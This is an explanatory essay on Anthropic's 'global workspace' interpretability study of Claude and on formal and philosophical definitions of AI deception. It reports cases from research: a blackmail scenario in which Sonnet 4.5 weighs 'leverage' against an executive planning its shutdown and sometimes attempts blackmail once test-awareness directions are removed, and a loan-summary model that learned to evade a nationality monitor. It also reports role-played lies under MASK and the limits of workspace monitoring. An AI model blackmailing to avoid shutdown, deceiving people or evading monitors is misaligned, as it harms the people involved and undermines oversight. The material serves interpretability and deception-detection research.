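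These swaps resemble interchange interventions, but they don't depend on searching for an alignment map, a search that can produce a match by itself. Gurnee and colleagues computed the lens from general text, without reference to spiders or legs, so they could not have fitted its directions to the answers they hoped for. They did choose the layers and the strength of each swap.

### Control and flexible use

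To test control, the researchers asked Claude to copy a sentence about a painting while working out 3² - 2 in its head. As Claude copied the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven", though Claude wrote nothing about arithmetic. When the researchers told Claude to ignore a subject, it appeared in the lens less often than when they told Claude to concentrate on it, but more often than when they didn't mention it. People have the same trouble when told not to think of a white bear.

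The evidence for flexible use is more mixed. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that swapping "France" for "China" changed Claude's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency accordingly. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, rising to 101 at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only faintly present in the lens. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in directions that don't match their tokens.

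### What Claude can do without the workspace

The clearest demonstration of selectivity used passages in Spanish and other languages. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, Claude said a Spanish passage was in French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. Claude must have used information about the language in every case, but only some of its answers depended on the J-space.

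A test involving line length gave a similar result. Claude keeps track of how many characters it has written so that it knows when to start a new line. While it did this, no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and Claude answered 46. A swap that replaced numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed its answer to 65 but had no effect on where it broke lines.

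The researchers also suppressed the J-space as a whole by removing the ten strongest token directions at each position over a range of layers. They spared any token already among Claude's ten most likely next words, so that they would not simply stop it from saying its answer. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Claude could still answer multiple-choice questions, judge whether a review was positive and find facts in a passage about as well as before. But Sonnet 4.5 did worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at summarising, translating, completing analogies and writing sonnets. Suppression hurt performance on school mathematics problems less when Claude could write out its working, presumably because the text then stored the intermediate results.

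Gurnee and colleagues describe the surviving abilities as automatic and the others as flexible. This works for grammar and line breaks, but it is less obvious why translation should be flexible and a multiple-choice exam automatic. They suggest that researchers could define an automatic task as one that doesn't need the J-space. The claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would then be true by definition. Testing it would require specifying in advance which tasks are automatic, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet do so for most tasks.

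### What the theory contributed

The lens alone shows which words an activation makes more likely. Global workspace theory gave the researchers a reason to ask whether the same directions are also used in reasoning and control but not in routine tasks. Of the five properties, only report was built into the method, so the other four could have failed to appear.

The theory also led to new experiments. After seeing a draft, Dehaene and Naccache pointed out that it did not demonstrate "ignition", the sudden, all-or-nothing way information enters the workspace in people. The researchers then gave Claude blends of two country names, mixing the input vectors in different proportions. In the early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the proportions. From a little over a third of the way through the network, they stayed close to those for one country or the other and switched sharply at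 a threshold.

Another new experiment used a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, which implies France without naming it. The researchers asked Claude either to name the country or to name a different one. When they removed the direction for the implied concept from early workspace layers, Claude could still name France when asked to, but it wrongly answered "France" about five times as often when asked for a different country. Psychologists use a similar test to find out when people can deliberately override an automatic response.

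Gurnee and colleagues drew a further prediction from the workspace account. If Claude reasons with things it could say, training it to say something different when interrupted should change what it does when nobody interrupts. They trained Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles whenever someone paused a task and asked it to. On a test involving a software bug made up in an earlier step, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 without anyone asking it to reflect. Removing 176 directions for words such as "ethical" and "honestly" brought the score back to 0.22. Nanda admires the technique but thinks many theories of language models could have suggested it, so he doesn't count it as much evidence for the workspace account.

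### What the mathematics contributed, and what the researchers chose

The mathematics made the comparison with a human mind testable. No one could have predicted from the word "workspace" alone that 6 or 7% of a concept's variance would account for most of Claude's ability to report it. The researchers also measured broadcasting. In the middle layers, the next feed-forward step amplified J-space directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones. When the researchers switched off the 1% of attention heads that best copied these directions from one position to another, Claude correctly reported a concept they had planted in its activations 9% of the time, down from 54%.

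Other parts of the result depend on choices that were not determined by the theory or the mathematics, such as the sparsity limit k, which the researchers call somewhat arbitrary. They set it at 16 when splitting concepts for the naming task and 25 for the two-step questions, and they removed 10 directions in the suppression tests. The figure of 25 has some support, because beyond about that many directions, adding another typically improved the match no more than adding a random one.

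The 25 directions do not each represent a separate idea. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time across all the workspace layers, and one or two in any single layer. When the words were all animals, nearly all 80 were present after Claude had read the first few, including animals it had not read yet. The lens apparently showed the category "animals" as many animal names. How much the workspace holds therefore depends on what counts as one item. Dehaene and Naccache say that most estimates for people are three or four items.

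The word "workspace" was also a choice, and Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, distinguish three claims it could express. The weakest, which they think the study strongly supports, is that some of Claude's representations are available for report and reasoning. A stronger claim is that these representations form a single stream with shared mechanisms, and they find the evidence for this suggestive but inconclusive. The strongest is that the stream connects specialised modules, as the original theory requires, but the study doesn't show that Claude has such modules.

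The researchers also point out that the J-space's wide influence may come partly from how they found it. The lens selects directions for their effects on later words, and such directions are likely to have large effects inside the network too.

Nanda prefers to speak of a "cognitive space" or working memory, and his reasons for expecting one don't depend on a theory of consciousness. A network that works out (3 + 4) × 2 in one pass probably has to store the 7 somewhere. If many circuits can produce or use that number, storing it in a shared format is efficient. He finds the evidence for such a space overwhelming, but is less sure of its detailed properties and takes no firm position on the comparison with the brain.

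Dehaene and Naccache call the study a landmark in consciousness research. The theory is partly theirs, so their praise is informed but not disinterested. Dehaene also used Claude Opus 4.8 to help draft the commentary. They list several differences between the model and the brain. In the brain, signals travel round loops that can sustain a thought, while a transformer passes information through its layers once for each token. Their theory also predicts special neurons with long connections, whereas the J-space shares its neurons with the model's other processing. They don't think this second difference matters for whether a machine could be conscious in their sense. Butlin and colleagues consider the study evidence of access consciousness, but they remain highly uncertain about whether Claude experiences anything.

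### Repeating the study on another model

Anthropic gave Nanda an early draft, and he and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, tried to repeat the main experiments on Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B. They computed the lens from 25 prompts instead of 1,000, which the original study suggests makes little difference.

The replication on Qwen had mixed results. Swaps only weakly changed what Qwen reported. Qwen was moderately successful at holding concepts in mind, and the boundaries between its groups of layers were less clear than in Claude. Tests with several languages and with misspelled words worked. The experiments on planned rhymes and arithmetic failed, possibly because of mistakes in the replication or Qwen's weaker abilities.

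On the two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept changed Qwen's answers, but swapping the final answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. If a network stores Paris as something like "France" plus "capital city", a swap that changes France will partly change Paris too, without any second step of reasoning. So this part of the replication doesn't show that Qwen reasons in two steps, even though many of the swaps had the expected effect.

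The team also found a pattern that the original study had not, in which Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" often appeared in the lens when Qwen read an ambiguous sentence, such as the first line of what might be a poem. Qwen normally recognised the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", but in one run where the researchers pushed the activations away from these tokens, it praised the nutritional value of eggs. Nanda thinks English-speaking models may have similar states that the lens cannot show, because English has no single token for such a phrase. These results are preliminary, and the tokens may just be a sign of confusion.

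### What the lens leaves out

The lens can show assessments that a model does not write down. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and discovers that an executive who is about to shut it down is having an affair. Before Sonnet wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional". Sonnet did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. The researchers then removed the directions for words connected with tests and fiction. Sonnet now said that the situation was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. It still refused in the great majority of runs, usually because it considered blackmail wrong. Nanda points out that removing the directions might have worked mainly by preventing Sonnet from writing such words, since what a model writes affects what it does next.

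A list such as "spider", "legs" and "eight" is still far from the thought log that Chalmers wants, because the lens doesn't show how the words fit together. For example, the concept of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to an AI system in a web page or document, appears as two separate words. Gurnee and colleagues also found lists they could not interpret, and little readable content in the first third of the network. They don't know whether that part has nothing to read or the lens fails there.

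The global workspace study also does not claim that watching the J-space would be enough to catch a dangerous model. If Claude can break lines without using the J-space, a model that had practised some form of misbehaviour often enough might be able to misbehave without using it. The lens also shows what is in the workspace but not how it got there, and the study identifies no mechanism that determines what enters. To find one, researchers would have to trace the circuits that write to the workspace, so an explanation at this level still depends partly on the kind of mechanistic research that Hendrycks and Hiscott consider misguided.

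## Concepts that resist a single formal definition

Many people want explanations of AI systems so that they can catch deception. Researchers have to decide what counts as deception whether they look for it in a network's activations or in what the network writes, and philosophers have never agreed on a definition. Deception does have a mathematical definition, so it is a better test of what a formal definition adds than the Alignment Research Center's idea of a result reached "for the wrong reasons", which has none.

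### The ordinary concept

On the traditional definition, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. A dictionary might define it more broadly, as causing someone to believe something false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* points out that this covers too much, since it would include a white object that looks red in a certain light and a person who passes on a mistake in good faith. Deception doesn't require a lie. If Pavel truthfully tells the distrustful Trofim that he is going to Pinsk, so that Trofim will conclude he is going to Minsk, Pavel has deceived him.

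Philosophers have objected to nearly every part of this definition. Suppose Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and it turns out to be dangerous. He seems to have deceived her, although he did not believe that what he said was false. People can also deceive someone by prolonging a false belief they already had. If Andrew makes Ben believe in vampires by operating on his brain, some philosophers would say this isn't deception, because Andrew gave Ben no evidence. They also disagree about whether someone who hides part of a newspaper so that a reader won't learn of an earthquake deceives the reader or only keeps them ignorant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out seven definitions that result from accepting different objections.

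### A formal definition

In *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), Francis Rhys Ward and three colleagues gave a definition for causal games. A causal game is a causal model in which some variables are agents' decisions and others are the payoffs that the agents try to maximise. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, restate the definition as follows. An agent S deceives an agent T about a statement φ if

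1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
2. T believes φ, and φ is false, and
3. S does not believe φ.

Belief and intention can both be defined by an agent's behaviour, without examining its internals. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed φ to be true, and would act differently if it had observed φ to be false. An agent intentionally causes an outcome if it would have been just as content with another course of action had the outcome been guaranteed.

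Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, apply this to a small war game. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and only the defender knows which. The defender stands firm or retreats, and the attacker sees this before deciding whether to attack. The attacker earns 1 point for attacking a weak defender or leaving a strong one alone. The defender earns 2 points if it is not attacked, plus 1 for standing firm when strong or retreating when weak.

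In the equilibrium that Sahbane and colleagues study, the defender always stands firm, and the attacker attacks only if the defender retreats. A weak defender gets 2 points this way, and would get only 1 by retreating. Take a round in which the defender is weak:

- The attacker holds off, as it would if it had seen a strong defender, and it would have attacked if it had seen a weak one. So it believes, falsely, that the defender is strong.
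- If the attacker were certain to hold off anyway, the weak defender would retreat and collect 3 points. So it stood firm in order to prevent the attack.
- The defender would have stood firm whether it was strong or weak, so it does not meet the test for believing that it is strong.

All the conditions hold, so the defender has deceived the attacker. The traditional definition gives a less certain answer. Because the defender always stands firm, the attacker learns nothing from seeing it do so and remains 90% confident that the defender is strong. The defender has preserved the attacker's false belief rather than created it.

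### What the definition settles and what it assumes

A computer can work out whether a strategy is deceptive once someone has written down the game. Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that checks every possible situation in a game, and used it during training to reject deceptive strategies. In both games they tried, the agent learned the best honest strategy. They compared this with a cruder safeguard, which trains the agent as if it had no influence on the other player. That worked in the war game but failed in a game where the agent could earn points only by influencing the other player. The cruder safeguard discourages all influence, so it can't separate deceiving from informing as the formal definition does.

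However, the calculation uses an unusual notion of belief. With these payoffs, the attacker would also hold off if it were only 51% confident that the defender was strong, and under the definition it would still count as believing that the defender was strong. With only two options, the attacker cannot show that it is unsure. If it could send a scout, doing so might reveal that it had no belief either way. The test gives an even odder result for the defender. Starace and colleagues note that if an agent acts the same way whether a statement is true or false, its behaviour does not reveal what it believes. A weak defender that has just inspected its own troops therefore doesn't count as believing that it is weak. The definition avoids this problem by requiring only that S not believe φ, but as a result it also covers people like Michael, who have no opinion.

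The table applies three definitions to the cases so far. The broader definition also covers prolonging a false belief and keeping someone from learning the truth.

| Case | Traditional definition | Broader definition | Causal-game definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael persuades Gertrude that the bridge is safe | No | Arguably | Yes, if he wanted her to cross |
| Andrew operates on Ben's brain | Yes | Yes | Yes, if he wanted Ben to act on the belief |
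| Someone hides the news of an earthquake | No | Yes | Only if the reader acts as though there had been no earthquake, as the person intended |
| A weak defender stands firm | Doubtful, since the attacker already had the belief | Yes | Yes |

Formalising intention requires further assumptions. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob intends to get the money, because he wouldn't light the fire if he were going to get it anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. These conclusions depend on how Bob himself sees the situation. To infer an agent's intentions from behaviour alone, Ward and colleagues have to assume that the agent responds optimally to every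 change in its circumstances and that its observers use the same causal model as the agent.

Ward and colleagues tried the behavioural test on GPT-4. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 for a user, but refused when he added that he already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, because it stopped helping once that outcome was guaranteed. They suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case it had no such intention. Or it may have recognised them all along, and the mention of C-4 made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. The teaching might then have been intentional. Applying the formula doesn't settle which reading is right, because they differ over which causal model and which goals to put into it.

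### Why deception detectors are hard to evaluate

People who build deception detectors face the same difficulty. To measure a detector's accuracy, they need clearly deceptive examples and clearly honest ones. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have such examples. The dangerous cases involve strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. To label an example as strategic, researchers must therefore first interpret what the model believes and wants.

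Some deception is instinctive, as when an opossum plays dead, whereas a poker player bluffs to make an opponent believe something false. A dog that whines at the door and then runs out to play is harder to classify. It may want its owner to think it needs the toilet, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical, that suggests a learned habit.

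Researchers trained a language model to summarise loan applications, and rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically. This fooled the monitor, but Smith and colleagues think the model had probably picked up a habit of harsher wording, without any plan to conceal anything.

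Models also readily play roles. In one example from MASK, a test of honesty, the model is a secret service agent, and the president asks it whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied to him, but it also described its rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues asked it who was most likely to write such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers. An actor who says false things on stage isn't deceiving the audience, and Gemini may have been playing a part in much the same way.

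In another case, a user told Gemma 3 27B that a correct answer to a question about viruses would help him build a bioweapon, and asked for a single-letter answer. Gemma gave a wrong answer, but often then told the user that it was trying to disrupt his plan. This disclosure makes the wrong answer harder to classify as a lie, even one told for a good cause.

A prompt can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, and Gemini stuck to this claim so firmly that they think it probably came to believe it. If so, Gemini was mistaken about its identity, not lying.

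Some accounts, like Dennett's, attribute beliefs to a system if doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Observers who know what an agent does and what it wants can often infer what it believes. It is a good guess that an animal wants food and safety. With a language model, both the beliefs and the goals are uncertain, and in an ordinary conversation the model's only actions are further statements.

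Smith and colleagues don't think the problem is insoluble, and they considered several ways around it. Researchers could look for statements that a model knows to be false, but they would still need to know what it believes. They could take their labels from the chain of thought, which works when a model writes down its plan to deceive. But these labels would mark all unwritten deception as honest, and GPT-6 Astra can already do much more without writing out its reasoning than earlier models could. Researchers could also train a false belief into a model, but they would then have to check that the model had adopted it. Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about agents that use software tools, because an agent's actions can contradict what it says.

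The causal-game definition can't supply the missing labels, because someone would first have to decide which game Gemini was playing and whether the other player was the president in the story or the researcher who wrote it.

### Live theory

Groundless, a community that works on AI alignment, holds that nobody can define a single formalism for deception or for most other meaningful concepts. It promotes an alternative called live theory, which the researcher Sahil developed with several colleagues. They argue that a concept such as deception or harm can have many formal definitions that are not versions of one general formula. They conclude that researchers should share the informal insight behind the concept, and that AI should write a formal definition for each setting.

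Groundless explains this by analogy with email. A conference organiser can write a template that begins "Dear {FirstName}" and let a program fill in the names. With a language model, the organiser can instead describe what the invitation should achieve, and the model can write each guest a different email that need not share any wording with the others. A conventional theory is like the template because people apply it by putting values into fixed variables. In live theory, an expert writes a "theory-prompt" that conveys the insight, someone with a practical problem writes an "application-prompt" that describes the setting, and AI combines the two prompts into a definition for that setting.

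AI might turn an insight about deception into something like the causal-game definition if the setting is a two-player game. If a company wants to audit a sales chatbot, AI might instead produce a rule about which defects the chatbot has to mention. Neither is a special case of the other. Lawmakers already use their own definition. As Starace and colleagues describe it, the European Union's AI Act bans deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, a condition the other definitions don't include.

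Sahil and his colleagues take encouragement from Terence Tao's description of how people learn mathematics. Students begin with loose intuitions, then learn to prove everything carefully. Later they reach what Tao calls the "post-rigorous" stage, where they again think mostly by intuition but can turn it into a rigorous argument when they need to. Supporters of live theory conclude that the intuition is itself mathematical knowledge, and that people could pass it on directly with AI's help.

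Their example of a shared insight comes from economics. In *Inflation is Conflict*, Guido Lorenzoni and Iván Werning argue that the immediate cause of inflation is disagreement over relative prices. Suppose workers want an hour's pay to buy two meals, while restaurants want it to buy only one and a half. If a meal costs $10, workers ask for $20 an hour. Restaurants then charge $13.33, workers ask for $26.67, and prices rise by a third in every round. Lorenzoni and Werning work out what the idea implies in several different models, rather than offering one master model, and say that it "sits on top of most models".

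### Disagreement, refutation and checking

Suppose two teams share the insight that deceiving people means getting them to act on a falsehood. AI gives one team a definition that covers withholding information and the other a definition that doesn't. Both teams test a chatbot that never mentions a product's defects. One team reports deception and the other doesn't, though each thinks the other is using the same theory. A shared written definition would at least have given them the same text to argue about.

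Supporters of live theory compare it to giving people good translation tools instead of making everyone speak one language. But a translation that leaves out differences in meaning can hide a disagreement. Teams that define a concept differently would learn more by applying both definitions to the same list of cases, which would show where they disagree, though not who is right.

It is harder to say what would refute an informal insight. If a generated definition gives an absurd result, people can blame the AI's translation and ask for another. Deutsch's requirement that a good explanation be hard to vary was meant to rule out this kind of rescue. The account of inflation is easier to test because Lorenzoni and Werning worked it out in models that other economists can check. A plausible model in which prices kept rising although everyone agreed on relative prices would count against it. Groundless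 aims to transmit insights reliably but does not describe a comparable test. A theory-prompt could include one, such as a list of cases that every generated definition must classify correctly. People would then have a reason to give up an insight if AI repeatedly failed to produce a definition that passed.

Supporters say that people would check whether a definition fits its setting. They expect AI to produce valid mathematics but not to judge relevance well, so it would need the kind of guidance that a graduate student gets. This is sensible, but it reduces the work saved. Experts can examine a textbook definition once and thousands of people can then rely on it, whereas someone has to examine each definition that AI writes for a new setting. The comparison with Tao's mathematicians is also imperfect, because researchers who study deception lack their common training. Mathematicians can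 mistranslate their intuitions too, but they have all been through the rigorous stage and share definitions that help colleagues find the mistake.

Live theory itself has been difficult to convey. *Scaling What Used Not to Scale*, a sympathetic introduction, presents it as the successor to systematic thinking but offers only a "best guess" at what it is. Adiga's *Live Conversational Threads* describes a tool that lets people mark insights in a research conversation and turn them into formal versions suited to their own context. Researchers might learn more by giving two people the same conversation and checking whether the tool produces compatible definitions.

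### Cheap formalisation

Live theory depends on a forecast by Sahil and his colleagues. They expected a period when every researcher would have AI "math agents" that turn informal prompts into valid mathematics almost instantly and at very low cost. These agents would write definitions and models as well as proofs, but would be only moderately creative.

By autumn 2026, AI was well ahead of part of this forecast. In September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The company reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) that dozens of agents working under one researcher wrote it in 11 days. In October, the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof of about 15,000 pages. According to its *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), dozens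 of agents directed by its staff finished in 24 days and exposed mostly minor errors in the published arguments. AI systems had also solved famous open problems, which takes more than moderate creativity. Neither project was instant, but defining deception for a small game is a far smaller job, so a lack of speed is unlikely to hold live theory back.

Both projects, however, began with a theorem that mathematicians had already stated. Fermat's Last Theorem says that

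aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is a whole number greater than 2. A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes this statement as written. It can't confirm that the statement is the one people had in mind, but in this case any reader who knows some algebra can see that it is. With deception, people disagree about exactly that step. A checker could verify that the weak defender deceives the attacker under the causal-game definition, and it could just as easily verify a different verdict under a different definition.

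Starace and colleagues report that 39% of the 18 papers in their review of deceptive algorithms in games gave no formal definition of deception. If AI can write out all seven of the philosophers' definitions in an afternoon, prove which ones imply which, and find the simplest case where any two give different results, researchers will have less excuse for leaving their definition vague and will know what they are committing themselves to when they pick one.

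Such a search might well find the case of Michael and the bridge, on which the traditional and causal-game definitions disagree. People would still have to decide whether he deceived Gertrude, and the answer could reasonably depend on why they were asking. A court deciding whether he should compensate her might say yes. A researcher who wants to catch AI systems that knowingly spread falsehoods might say no, because Michael didn't know that the bridge was dangerous.
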